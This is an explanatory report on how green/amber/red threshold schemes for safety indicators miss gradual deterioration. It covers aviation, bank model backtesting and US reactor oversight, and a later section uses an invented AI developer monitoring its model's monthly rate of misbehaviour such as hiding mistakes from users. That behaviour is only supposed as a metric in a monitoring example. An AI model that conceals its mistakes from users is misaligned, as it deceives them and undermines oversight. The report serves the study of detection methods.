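# Detecting Gradual Deterioration in Safety Indicators Monitored by Thresholds

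## What is a traffic-light scheme for safety indicators?

A traffic-light scheme is a way of monitoring safety in which an organisation repeatedly takes the same measurements and reports each one as green, amber or red. Suppose a country's aviation regulator uses one for runway incursions, which occur when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. The country's airports handle a million take-offs and landings (movements) each quarter, and the regulator tracks incursions per 100,000 movements. A rate below 5.0 is green, 5.0 to 8.0 is amber, and above 8.0 is red. Over two years, the quarterly rates are 2.1, 2.4, 2.8, 3.1, 3.5, 3.9, 4.3 and 4.7. The regulator's board receives eight green reports, even though incursions rose from each quarter to the next and more than doubled overall, from 21 to 47 a quarter.

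Nobody in this invented case broke a rule or hid a number. The scheme worked as designed, but a board member who saw only the colours would not have known that anything was changing. This report examines when such schemes miss a slow decline and which methods would detect it sooner.

### Indicators, thresholds and bands

The incursion rate is a *safety indicator*, a quantity that people measure repeatedly because they think it tracks how safe a system or organisation is. A *threshold* is a value, fixed in advance, at which a reading's classification changes and usually the required response does too. Here the thresholds are 5.0 and 8.0. The range between two thresholds is a *band*, and every reading within a band receives the same colour and response.

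The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, calls safety indicators "safety performance indicators" and a threshold a "trigger". Its *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* defines a trigger as a value that starts "an evaluation, decision, adjustment or remedial action". Other regulators use "alert level" or "action level" for much the same thing.

The *reference baseline* is the fixed earlier level against which people compare later readings to judge whether an indicator has worsened. In the invented case it is 2.1. In a worked example from ICAO it is the 2018 level of 100 runway excursions (aircraft running off the runway) per million movements. *Gradual deterioration*, or slow drift, is a sustained worsening in small steps, none of which is alarming alone. The largest single step in the incursion figures was 0.4.

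An indicator's level is its latest reading, and its trend is the direction and speed of its movement over several readings. An ordinary threshold applies only to the level, so a rate of 4.7 is green whether it has risen from 2.1 or fallen from 7. For some indicators, ICAO advises organisations to watch the trend and set no target. Its example is the number of safety reports that staff file, because a ceiling would discourage reporting and a quota would bring in trivial reports.

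Indicators also differ in how early they can reveal a problem. Lagging indicators measure events that have already happened, such as collisions between vehicles on the airport apron. Leading indicators measure the processes and inputs that are supposed to prevent such events. ICAO's examples include the percentage of staff who complete safety training on time and the frequency of bird scaring. A leading indicator gives early warning only if the activity it measures affects accidents. ICAO therefore wants a clear link between the two kinds, and wants organisations to define the lagging indicator before the leading one.

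Lagging indicators that count the most serious events are close to useless for spotting slow decline, because the events are so rare. ICAO points out that a year may bring one accident or none, which is too few to show a trend, and that a clean record can give false confidence to an organisation that is close to an accident. *The UK National Aviation Safety Plan 2022-2024*, published by the UK CAA, reports that no one had died on a commercial airline in the UK since 1989, so an indicator counting those deaths would have stayed green under any threshold that anyone would choose. Yet in 2020 and 2021, commercial aircraft above 5,700 kg had five non-fatal accidents and 39 serious incidents, and the regulator classed 16 of those incidents under loss of control in flight. The plan concludes that the safer aviation gets, the further back in the chain of events people must look.

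Discussions of AI also use two terms from risk management. A *key risk indicator* (KRI) measures how large a source of risk is. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI model's performance on specific tasks as an example. When a KRI reaches its threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are strong enough for a model of that capability. A *key control indicator* (KCI), such as the success rate of the protections around a deployed model, measures how well a safeguard works. The framework sets a minimum KCI value for every KRI threshold, so that a more dangerous model must have better safeguards to keep the risk tolerable.

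### From a measurement to a response

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the country's aviation regulator, runs a traffic-light scheme for the whole national system. UK CAA's *State safety performance* briefly describes a dashboard of traffic lights, based on a series of safety performance indicators, that goes to a committee called the State Safety Board.

A traffic-light scheme starts with choosing indicators, ideally based on the organisation's objectives. The primary objectives in the UK CAA's *State safety objectives* are no fatal accidents in commercial aeroplanes or helicopters under UK oversight, and no deaths on the ground in the UK from any aviation accident. Such accidents are rare, so for its indicators the CAA counts a wider range of occurrences and assesses contributing factors qualitatively. ICAO warns that an organisation's first indicators will probably be whatever is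 convenient to capture. It also wants a written definition of each indicator, covering what it measures and for whom, the units, the data source, how often someone collects the data, and who has to act on it.

Much of the data behind the readings in aviation comes from reports that the industry must file by law after certain kinds of occurrence. Analysts usually turn the counts into rates, because counts can rise simply because traffic has grown. In an ICAO example, air traffic control records three altitude busts, in which an aircraft strays from its assigned altitude, in July and six in August. Traffic also doubled, so the rate stayed the same, although ICAO writes that it fell. Readings can also change because reporting has changed. People may report less for a while after a change in operating practice, and a change in the rules that protect reporters can produce a surge in reports.

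Analysts next compare each reading with the thresholds, which they may have based on how much harm the organisation will tolerate or on the indicator's past variation. Under guidance from Tanzania's aviation regulator, TCAA, the number of occurrences in a monitoring period is acceptable as long as the rate does not breach the alert level. By that rule, all eight quarters in the invented case were acceptable, each judged without reference to the other seven.

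The comparison gives a colour. ICAO describes a way to summarise the results further. The organisation marks each target and trigger as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, or awards points and adds them up to score the whole package of indicators. In the UK, senior people from the Department for Transport, the CAA, the accident investigation branch, the military regulator and the body that assists the overseas territories read the dashboard. Under the terms of reference in UK CAA's *State Safety Programme stakeholders*, they meet quarterly and base their decisions on analysed data presented in a dashboard.

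A colour other than green should prompt some response. ICAO suggests stepped triggers, so that larger excesses are reported to more senior managers and with more urgency, but those managers decide whether the circumstances require remedial action. The CAA lists safety improvement actions, targeted oversight and policy changes as possible interventions. Its description of the dashboard doesn't give the values that separate the colours or a fixed response to each colour, so an outsider cannot tell how firmly the board has committed itself to act.

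A different part of the CAA, the Airworthiness Safety Review Panel, publishes cases in which a threshold crossing did lead to action. Two appear in UK CAA's *Safety Performance Indicators*. One concerns fixed-wing aircraft that flew past the due date of a maintenance check because of missed tasks, planning failures or errors in the records. The other concerns fuselage damage, where contact with ground equipment had raised the quarterly rate. In both, the indicator had exceeded its action level "with a continuing trend", and the CAA responded with recommendations, for instance that maintenance organisations check that their risk registers covered the problem and look for root causes across the whole fleet. The CAA gives no figures in these notices. The most useful missing detail is how many quarters the rates had been climbing before they reached the action level.

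### Why organisations use them

Traffic-light schemes are attractive because they are quick to read. A board that meets four times a year and is responsible for a national aviation system cannot study every time series, but it can use the colours to find the few indicators that need its attention. According to ICAO, readily available, easily interpreted information also helps reduce bias, influence and human error in decisions.

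The better argument for thresholds is probably that they commit people in advance. People choose the value 5.0 before they know which airport will have a reading of 5.2 or whose budget it will affect. When that reading comes in, they can still argue about what to do, but it is much harder for them to argue that 5.2 is fine. Campos and colleagues similarly criticise AI developers that have not defined how much risk they will tolerate, because without such a limit, risk can keep increasing while the safeguards become less and less adequate. Thresholds therefore defend against one form of slow decline, in which managers judge every reading afresh and find each one just about tolerable. Anyone who proposes to abolish thresholds because they miss drift has to say what would replace that defence.

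ICAO is cautious about triggers, despite their popularity. It says they suit purely technical systems that produce large amounts of data, such as monitored aircraft engines, and become less reliable and less meaningful where people are a large part of the system. Its international standards on safety management do not require a trigger for every indicator.

### What a colour leaves out

A colour shows which band a reading falls in, but not where it lies within that band. In the invented case, a rise from 4.9 to 5.1 changes the colour, while a rise from 2.1 to 4.7, thirteen times as large, does not. Because the colour depends only on the latest reading, it also doesn't show whether the rate is rising or falling, or how far it is from the baseline. Nor does it show how reliable the reading is. A rate of 4.7 is green whether it is based on 47 incursions at busy airports or on a handful at quiet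 ones, where one more incursion could have turned it amber.

The loss is greater when a board looks at many indicators together. If twenty indicators each worsen by a third but stay within their green bands, the board still sees twenty greens. Simultaneous worsening across unrelated measures might point to a shared cause, such as a shortage of experienced staff, but the colours do not show it.

The analysts still have the numbers, and the CAA states that it constantly monitors its indicators for trends. But someone then has to decide when a trend deserves the board's attention. Unless the organisation has also settled that in advance, the decision lacks the prior commitment that made thresholds attractive.

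### False alarms and missed detections

A monitoring rule can fail in two ways. It can give a signal when nothing has changed, which is a *false alarm*, or give no signal when the indicator has truly worsened, which is a *missed detection*.

| | Amber or red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| **The indicator has truly worsened** | Correct signal | Missed detection |
| **Nothing has changed** | False alarm | Correct absence of a signal |

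Both errors happen because readings vary by chance. If incursions occur independently, which is a simplification, a country whose true rate stays at 4.5 per 100,000 movements will still record 5.0 or more in about a quarter of its readings. If the true rate rises to 5.5, a little under a quarter of the readings will still be green. For any one rule applied to single readings, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Moving the amber line to 6.0, for example, reduces the false alarms to about 2% but leaves nearly three-quarters of the readings green at a true rate of 5.5.

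How serious each error is depends on how the organisation responds to a signal. ICAO stresses that a triggered indicator does not necessarily mean failure, only that the activity has moved past a predetermined limit and that decision makers should look into it. An organisation can tolerate many false alarms if checking them takes little effort, but not if every amber grounds aircraft, in which case its managers will want a higher threshold.

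The eight green quarters at the start are a different kind of missed detection, because chance had little to do with them. The true rate rose and the readings rose with it, all inside the green band. One more step of 0.4 would take the rate to 5.1 and turn the report amber, two years after the first reading. If the board only wants to know whether the rate is tolerable, it is fair to say there was nothing to detect, since 4.7 was acceptable when the board chose 5.0 as the threshold and is acceptable now. But the scheme is inadequate if the board also wants to learn, before the rate reaches the threshold, that incursions have doubled.

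## How are the boundaries between green, amber and red set?

The regulator in the invented case set its amber line at 5.0 runway incursions per 100,000 movements. It could have chosen that number by two different methods, and the meaning of the colours would depend on which one it used.

One way to set a boundary is to decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts estimate how often an incursion ends in a collision, the regulator decides how many collisions are acceptable, and the threshold is set at the incursion rate expected to cause that many. This kind of threshold is called a *tolerance limit*. A reading above it means there is too much risk, whether or not anything has changed. AI developers also intend their capability thresholds as tolerance limits.

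The other way is to base the boundary on how much the rate normally varies. If the true rate stays at 2.1 and incursions occur independently, most quarterly readings will fall between about 1.2 and 3.0, and a reading above 3.5 will be very rare. A boundary at 3.5 would be a *control limit*. A reading above it suggests that the true rate has risen, but the new rate may still be tolerable.

A tolerance limit requires a model linking the indicator to harm, and a control limit requires a run of past readings or some other standard of what is normal. Organisations often have only one of these. Banking supervisors use a control limit, the US nuclear regulator puts both kinds of limit on the same scale, and ICAO's method for aviation uses control limits that change every year.

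### Banking: how many bad days should a good model have?

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital against possible losses, and supervisors let some banks calculate the amount with their own risk models. If a model understates the risk, the bank could hold too little. The Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, therefore requires banks to compare their models' forecasts with what happened, a procedure called backtesting.

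The forecast is the *value-at-risk*, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. If today's value-at-risk is €10 million and the bank loses more than that, today is an *exception*. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, the indicator is the number of exceptions in the last 250 trading days, roughly a year. The bank counts exceptions twice, once using its actual losses and once using the losses it would have made if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged, and uses the higher count. A day with missing data also counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by losing records.

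Zero to four exceptions is green, five to nine is amber, and ten or more is red. These boundaries come from a short calculation in the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. Suppose the model is accurate, so that each day has a 1% chance of an exception, and suppose the days are independent. The number of exceptions then follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of exactly k exceptions is

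P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. An accurate model will have 2.5 exceptions a year on average. It has an 8.1% chance of none at all, and a 6.7% chance of exactly five.

The Committee then adds up these probabilities, starting from zero exceptions. Amber begins at the first count where the total reaches 95%. The probability of four or fewer exceptions is 89.22%, and the probability of five or fewer is 95.88%, so amber begins at five. Red begins at ten, where the total reaches 99.99%.

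An accurate model leaves green 10.8% of the time, rather than the 5% that the 95% rule might suggest, because the 95.88% includes the chance of exactly five exceptions, and five is already amber. To keep false alarms below 5%, the Committee would have had to start amber at six exceptions.

The same calculation with a higher exception rate gives the chance of missing a bad model. The table shows the error rates if a supervisor rejected every model that reached a given number of exceptions.

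| Reject at | Accurate model (1%) wrongly rejected | 2% model wrongly accepted | 3% model wrongly accepted | 4% model wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 exceptions | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 2.7% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 exceptions | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 45.5% |

A model whose exception rate has doubled to 2% therefore stays green 43.9% of the time, and one whose rate has tripled to 3% stays green 12.8% of the time. The Committee writes that accepting green results carries only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate model, which is fair for a rate of 3% or more but not for 2%.

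How much this matters depends on how far a 2% model understates risk. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the model's value-at-risk is about an eighth too low, which a supervisor might tolerate. The gap is larger for a 3% model. In its original *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the Committee pointed out that an accurate risk figure would be nearly 25% higher than one that covers only 97% of days.

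The Committee also rejected a single threshold because every row of the table has at least one high error rate. A supervisor who rejected models at three exceptions would reject nearly half of the accurate ones, and one who waited for ten would accept more than three-quarters of the models that produce exceptions at triple the proper rate. The Committee therefore set two thresholds, with amber between them. An amber count could have come from a good model or a bad one, though a bad one is generally more likely, and the supervisor should ask for more information.

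Supervisors respond to exceptions mainly by raising the bank's capital requirement. They calculate the requirement by multiplying the output of the bank's model, and the multiplier is 1.50 throughout the green zone, 1.70 at five exceptions, 1.92 at nine and 2.00 in the red zone. The first step, an increase of 13%, is based on the exception rate. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, and if results are normally distributed, raising the model's output by about 13% would bring that rate back to 1%. In the red zone the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use the model. Under the 1996 framework, a bank in the amber zone had to show that its model was sound to avoid the increase.

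The weakest assumption is that the days are independent. When markets change abruptly, a model calibrated on calmer times can produce several exceptions in a few weeks, all for the same reason. The Committee recognised this in 1996 and said that a supervisor might respond differently in such a case, but only under extraordinary circumstances. The percentages in the table are a rough guide to the size of the errors.

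The Committee set a much looser limit for individual trading desks. A desk loses the right to use the internal model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year against the forecast that losses should exceed on 1% of days, or more than 30 against the forecast that they should exceed on 2.5% of days. By the Committee's binomial figures, a desk with four times the intended exception rate would still pass the 12-exception test about 80% of the time.

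The bank-wide zones are control limits with an unusual baseline. They are set from the 1% rate that the model is supposed to deliver rather than from the bank's own history, so a bad year doesn't loosen the bank's limits.

### Nuclear power: two kinds of limit on one scale

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used its Reactor Oversight Process since April 2000. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that the previous system of rating plants had a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque. Plant operators now report 16 public indicators every quarter, and the NRC rates each one green, white, yellow or red, with white and yellow in place of amber. NRC inspectors also give colours to the problems they find on site, and the agency combines both sets of ratings in an "action matrix" with five levels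 of response.

NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains what each band is for:

- **Green:** the plant gets only the standard inspections, and the operator corrects its own problems.
- **White:** performance is outside the normal range but acceptable, and the NRC may increase its oversight.
- **Yellow:** performance is still acceptable, but with a significant loss of safety margin, and the NRC has to take specific action.
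- **Red:** the loss of margin is unacceptable, although some margin remains before the public faces undue risk.

NRC's *ROP Framework*, the agency's public explanation, uses milder terms than the technical document. It describes yellow as a "minimal" reduction in safety margin and red as a "significant" one, while the technical document uses "minimal" for white and "significant" for yellow. The public explanation also lists actions that may follow as performance declines, from meetings and extra inspections to a civil order or suspension of the operating licence.

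The boundary between green and white is in principle a control limit that defines normal by the performance of the rest of the industry. The NRC took the highest value that each plant had recorded for an indicator and picked a round number that left about 95% of plants in the green. It rejected using the mean plus two standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how far readings typically lie from their mean) because the very high readings of the worst plants would have raised the limit and made it more lenient. For two indicators, unplanned power changes and failures of safety systems, the NRC started from the industry mean plus one standard deviation instead of the 95% method, and later adjusted some of the values.

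The other two boundaries are tolerance limits based on probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers model the combinations of equipment failure and human error that could lead to an accident. The main output is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year of reactor operation. Analysts worsened the parameter behind each indicator in a sample of these models and measured how much the core damage frequency rose. White becomes yellow at the value that raises the frequency by 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and yellow becomes red at the value that raises it by 1 in 10,000.

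The NRC admits that no regulation defines unacceptable risk as a number. It took the first figure from its guidelines on permanent changes to a plant's licence, under which it would not accept an increase above 1 in 100,000. It argued that an uncorrected decline in performance amounts to a permanent change.

Three indicators show how differently this works out in practice.

| Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
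|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) per 7,000 hours of operation | above 3.0 | above 6.0 | above 25.0 |
| Reactor coolant leakage, as a share of the limit in the licence | above 50% | above 100% | none |
| Correct and timely decisions in emergency drills | below 90% | below 70% | none |

The thresholds for *unplanned scrams* follow the method closely. The rate is the number of scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, about a year at 80% capacity, and is calculated over the last four quarters. A plant with three scrams in 8,000 hours has a rate of 2.6 and is green. A fourth scram would raise the rate to 3.5 and make it white. The gap between the thresholds at 6 and 25 is wide because, in the risk models, a plant needs a great many scrams before the core damage frequency rises by 1 in 10,000.

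The NRC set the boundaries for *Coolant leakage* at 50% and 100% of the leakage allowed by the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence, rather than basing them directly on risk or past data. Plants typically run far below those limits, as the NRC noted when it discarded a similar indicator for leakage from the containment building because readings would rarely have left green. A plant whose coolant leakage rose from 4% of the limit to 40% would stay green throughout.

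The NRC used a faulty calculation to set the *drill* boundary at 90%. Inspection reports from 1994 to 1997 implied 51 failures in about 1,410 decisions, a success rate of 96%. The NRC took the square root of that percentage, 9.7 points, as the standard deviation, subtracted it and rounded the result up to 90%. It conceded that the method might not be mathematically rigorous. The NRC expected a plant to make about 120 decisions over two years. If these are independent, the standard deviation would be about 1.7 points, and a boundary one standard deviation below the average would be close to 95%. At a boundary of 90%, a plant that gets 8% of its decisions wrong, more than double the average failure rate, will usually be green. The experts who agreed on 90% considered it a high standard, and perhaps it is, but then it rests on their judgement rather than the calculation.

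The NRC checked whether the colours reflected performance by comparing the indicators with its earlier ratings of 17 reactors. The indicators could generally separate the poor reactors from the superior ones but were weaker on the average ones. The average group included Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found deep corrosion in the reactor vessel's lid in 2002. In a separate test of the indicator for radioactive releases, all six good performers stayed in the green band, but so did seven of the eleven poor ones.

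A control limit also goes out of date. According to King, US reactors have had roughly half as many scrams per year since 2020 as in the first five years of the process, despite a slight recent rise. NRC's *Quarterly Performance Indicators*, last updated in August 2025, still showed the boundary at 3.0. That boundary once marked off the worst 5% of plants but probably marks off fewer now, and a plant with a rate of 2.9 stands out more from its peers than it would have in 2000. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* records that 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category in the 2025 results, which cover inspection findings as well as indicators.

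The NRC revised the process substantially in 2025 and 2026, after Congress and the president told it to make oversight more efficient. In January 2025 it replaced an indicator for public warning sirens with one for emergency facilities and equipment. Its staff then set out to redesign the whole set of indicators but gave up, partly because industry representatives argued that the agency could already get the plant data it needed. The staff planned to review the indicators one at a time from January 2026.

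The larger changes concern what happens after a colour appears. In January 2026 the Commission decided that several white results would no longer add up to move a plant from the second level of response to the third (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). White inspection findings that the operator identified itself would no longer count in the action matrix, though inspectors would still follow them up. On 25 March the Commission adopted a smaller inspection programme. Together with other changes, some still proposals at the time, it reduces standard inspection hours by 38% (NRC, *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). New rules for screening inspectors' observations followed on 18 May (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026).

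The NRC justifies these cuts on the grounds that the industry's record has improved over 25 years, which it has. The Commission also instructed its staff to make sure that the process still catches declines as early as possible. But the old rule on white results was one of the few places where several moderate signals together carried extra weight. Inspectors are also supposed to find what the indicators don't measure. With fewer inspection hours, more depends on the indicators, whose boundaries the NRC has mostly left unchanged.

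### Aviation: last year's readings set this year's limits

ICAO's alert levels are the purest example of control limits. *Alert levels calculation*, a short ICAO teaching sheet, sets three alert lines for the new period at one, two and three standard deviations above the mean. Both the mean and the standard deviation are calculated from the indicator's readings in the preceding period.

In the sheet's example, the accident rates for four years are 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The mean is 3.0 and each reading is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5, and the alert lines for the fifth year are 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5. Two of the four readings used in the calculation lie exactly on the lowest line, which suggests that a single reading at that level would mean little. Four readings also give only a rough estimate of normal variation.

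The sheet has no rule for how many readings must cross a line. In the third edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2013), an alert required one reading above the highest line, two in a row above the middle line, or three in a row above the lowest. Counting consecutive readings helps detect small changes. If the true rate rises by one standard deviation and the readings vary normally, any single reading has about a 2% chance of exceeding the highest line, but three successive readings have about a 12% chance of all exceeding the lowest.

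The fourth edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) superseded the third entirely, but alert levels remain in use. A TCAA circular from September 2025 has a column for alert-level criteria beside its example indicators.

ICAO distinguishes these limits from targets, which are the levels an organisation hopes to achieve. In the manual's example, runway excursions start at 100 per million movements, and the targets for the next three years are fewer than 78, 64 and 55. A rate of 90 in the first year would miss the target, but whether it triggered an alert would depend on how much the rate had varied before.

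The method would have worked rather well in the invented case. The first four quarterly rates (2.1, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.1) have a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.4, which puts the alert lines at roughly 3.0, 3.4 and 3.7. The fifth rate, 3.5, is above the middle line. The sixth, 3.9, is above the highest line and triggers an alert, while the regulator's own scheme would stay green for at least two more quarters.

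But the analysts then recalculate the lines from the second year's readings, which range from 3.5 to 4.7. The new lines are at about 4.5, 5.0 and 5.4. If the rate settles at 4.4, more than double where it started, it will cross none of them. An indicator that fluctuates a lot also gets looser limits than a steady one, whatever the reason for the fluctuation. The NRC rejected the mean plus two standard deviations to avoid this leniency.

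### What does "green" assert?

The schemes use the same colour, or in ICAO's case the absence of an alert, for different claims.

| Scheme | What the reading is compared with | What green asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Basel backtesting | The 1% exception rate that the model should deliver | An accurate model could easily have produced this count |
| US reactors, scrams | Other US plants when the NRC set the boundary | The plant is not among the worst few by that standard |
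| US reactors, coolant leakage | The limit in the plant's licence | Leakage is no more than half of what the licence allows |
| ICAO alert lines | The same indicator in the preceding period | The rate is not unusually high by last period's standard |

Only the leakage boundary is tied directly to a legal limit, and the NRC says its link to risk is indirect at best. A green Basel result is weaker evidence of an accurate model than it looks, because the same exception count can also fit a model with twice the proper exception rate. A green scram rate shows that a plant is typical, which is reassuring only if typical plants are safe. The NRC checked this for its sample of plants and found that a scram rate at the boundary would add less than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly core damage frequency.

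ICAO's comparison is the only one of the four between an organisation and its own past, and that past is only one period long.

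## Can an indicator keep getting worse while every reading is green?

Yes. The runway incursion rate in the invented case rose from 2.1 to 4.7 while staying green, and it could have kept rising until it reached 5.0. This can happen for two reasons. First, a tolerance limit is often far from the normal readings because it is based on how much harm people will accept, regardless of how much the indicator usually varies. Second, the scheme checks each reading separately, so it treats eight successively higher readings the same as eight unrelated ones.

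The first cause is the way many organisations choose their colours. In manufacturing, as Flaig describes in *The Lights Are On, But Nobody Is Home* (2013), someone in authority specifies what makes a product acceptable, and the green band follows from that. The band can be set without checking where in it the readings normally fall.

### A decline of 0.05 points a month

An invented example shows how much each cause contributes. Suppose an AI developer runs the same test on its model every month. The test consists of many episodes, each of them one attempt by the model at a task, and the developer counts the episodes in which the model misbehaves, for instance by hiding a mistake from the user. The true rate of misbehaviour is 1.0% at the start, and readings below 2.0% are green. The true rate then rises by 0.05 percentage points a month, so that after t months it is

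rate = 1.0% + 0.05% × t

and it reaches the limit in month 20.

How soon the developer sees an amber reading depends on the number of episodes, because the failure rate (the share of episodes with misbehaviour) varies more by chance in small tests. If a test has n independent episodes, each with probability p of misbehaviour, the number of episodes with misbehaviour has a standard deviation of √(n × p × (1 − p)).

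With 10,000 episodes a month, the developer should find 100 failures at the start, and the limit is 200.

- Standard deviation: √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10 failures
- Distance to the limit: (200 − 100) / 10 = 10 standard deviations

With 1,000 episodes, it should find 10 failures, and the limit is 20.

- Standard deviation: √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1 failures
- Distance to the limit: (20 − 10) / 3.1 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations

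The chance of an amber reading in any month is the binomial probability of reaching the limit at that month's true rate. The probability that the developer has seen no amber so far is the product of the chances of green in each month to date. The table shows the results.

| Month | True rate | 10,000 episodes: amber this month | 10,000 episodes: any amber so far | 1,000 episodes: amber this month | 1,000 episodes: any amber so far |
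|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3% | 8% |
| 11 | 1.55% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 15% | 48% |
| 15 | 1.75% | 3% | 5% | 30% | 83% |
| 18 | 1.90% | 24% | 43% | 44% | 96% |
| 20 | 2.00% | 51% | 82% | 53% | 99% |

The developer with the larger test will probably get only green readings until month 18, when the true rate has almost doubled. The developer with the smaller test has roughly even odds of an amber reading by month 11. Ten times as much data therefore delays the first amber reading by about seven months.

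The smaller test is likely to produce a reading above the limit early because its readings vary so much. The larger test measures the decline far more accurately. By month 11 it should find 155 failures, more than five standard deviations above the starting level, and anyone who looked at the numbers would see that something had changed. The scheme doesn't use that accuracy, because the limit stays at 2.0% however precise the test becomes.

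Suppose the developer adds a control limit at 130 failures, three standard deviations above the starting level. The chance of a signal by month 5, when the true rate is 1.25%, is then slightly better than even. If the true rate had stayed at 1.0%, the same limit would give a false alarm about once in 40 years. The developer gains more than a year of notice without running any extra episodes. Running a larger test with only the limit of 200 would not have given any earlier notice.

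### Each reading judged alone

In the 1,000-episode test, the limit's distance from the starting level explains little of the delay. The limit is 3.2 standard deviations away, about where a statistician would put a control limit. The developer still has only an even chance of an amber reading by month 11, because one month's count contains too little information. The average count in month 11 is 15.5 failures, less than two standard deviations above the starting level of 10.

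The readings are much more informative when the developer combines them. Over the first eleven months, the developer should count about 143 failures, compared with about 110 for an unchanged model. The standard deviation of an unchanged model's eleven-month total is about 10.4, so the excess of 33 is more than three standard deviations. CUSUM charts detect this kind of gradual change by adding up successive deviations.

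That calculation needs a reliable starting rate. Without one, an analyst can compare an earlier part of the record with a later one. *Detection of Safety Deterioration in a Series of Accident Counts* proposes such a procedure for identifying sites where accidents have become more frequent than traffic or general trends would explain. The procedure checks for both steady deterioration and sudden jumps, in each case by testing the difference between two average counts.

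In the invented example, the 10,000-episode test should find about 705 failures in months 1 to 6 and 885 in months 7 to 12. The difference of 180 is about 4.5 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The 1,000-episode test should find about 70 and 88, a difference of only about 1.4 standard deviations. Comparing readings with one another helps both developers, but the smaller test still has too little data to show clearly that the failure rate rose.

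Judging each reading on its own also makes an amber easy to misread. Suppose the first amber in the smaller test comes in month 11. The next reading has an 81% chance of being green, even though the true rate has risen from 1.55% to 1.60%. If the developer held a meeting or adjusted a filter in between, it will be tempted to conclude that this fixed the problem.

Prevette (2007), in *Control-Chart Dashboards*, retells a story from W. Edwards Deming, who helped develop statistical quality control. A sugar refinery wanted to use no more than 3.5 tons of seawater per ton of product. At the end of each day, the plant put up a green slat if it had met the goal and a red one if it had missed it. The workers celebrated after a green slat and met after a red one to work out what had gone wrong. All their explanations were wrong, and the results never improved. Prevette, who ran the performance charts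 at Fluor Hanford, a contractor cleaning up a former nuclear weapons site in Washington state, blames colour schemes for much of this behaviour, because one extra injury in a month calls for management action if it pushes the count over an arbitrary threshold.

### When is a threshold enough?

A developer that chose the 2.0% threshold carefully could reply that nothing went wrong in the first nineteen months. It decided in advance that a rate just under 2.0% was acceptable, the rate stayed below that threshold, and the scheme would have turned amber at about the right time. Investigating a rise from 1.0% to 1.3% takes people away from more important problems.

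Setting a limit to catch problems earlier also produces more false alarms, which Prevette illustrates with a smoke detector. A building's owner, afraid of missing a fire, makes the alarm more sensitive. It starts going off for dust and burnt toast, the residents learn to ignore it, and when a real fire comes they are in more danger than before. If the developer with 1,000 episodes lowered its limit to 1.3%, the indicator would turn amber about one month in five even if the model had not changed. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision faced the same trade-off when it found that no single number of exceptions kept both false alarms and missed problems low.

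False alarms also increase with the number of indicators. Prevette produced 3,000 charts and data reports for Fluor Hanford in October 2006. If each had one new reading with a 0.3% probability of crossing its control limit by chance, about nine would have given false alarms that month. *Detection of Safety Deterioration in a Series of Accident Counts* allows for this by considering how many sites people can examine in detail and how many correct detections each further examination is likely to add.

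Whether the developer can afford to wait for its limit depends on how much time it has left when the rate gets there. If the decline continues at a steady pace,

warning time = (harm level − limit) / drift rate − response time

The harm level is the indicator value at which damage becomes unacceptable. The drift rate is how fast the indicator is worsening, and the response time is how long the organisation needs to find and fix the cause. A negative result means unacceptable damage occurs before the cause is fixed. The table applies the formula to the 2.0% limit, and all its other inputs are invented.

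| Harm level | Drift per month | Response time | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 0.05 points | 6 months | 20 − 6 = 14 months |
| 3.0% | 0.20 points | 6 months | 5 − 6 = −1 month |
| 3.0% | 0.05 points | 24 months | 20 − 24 = −4 months |
| 2.2% | 0.05 points | 6 months | 4 − 6 = −2 months |

The threshold works well in the first row, and it works better when the decline is slower. At half the drift rate, the developer would have 34 months to spare. A plain threshold therefore copes better with slow drift than with fast drift, provided that the limit is well short of the harm level and the organisation can respond quickly.

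How harm grows inside the green band also matters. Suppose every misbehaving episode does about the same damage, so total harm is proportional to the reading. Going from 1.0% to 1.9% then nearly doubles the damage, but the developer accepted that much when it chose the limit. It may still prefer 1.0%, but it hasn't been misled about the risk.

When several safeguards against the same accident get worse together, the risk of an accident rises faster than the failure rate of any one safeguard. If two independent safeguards each fail 1.0% of the time, and an accident happens only when both fail at once, there is one accident in 10,000 attempts. If both failure rates rise to 1.9%, both indicators are still green under a 2.0% limit, but there are now 3.6 accidents in 10,000 attempts. With three such safeguards, the same change would make an accident almost seven times as likely. A limit that makes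 sense for one safeguard can therefore be far too loose for several that are getting worse together.

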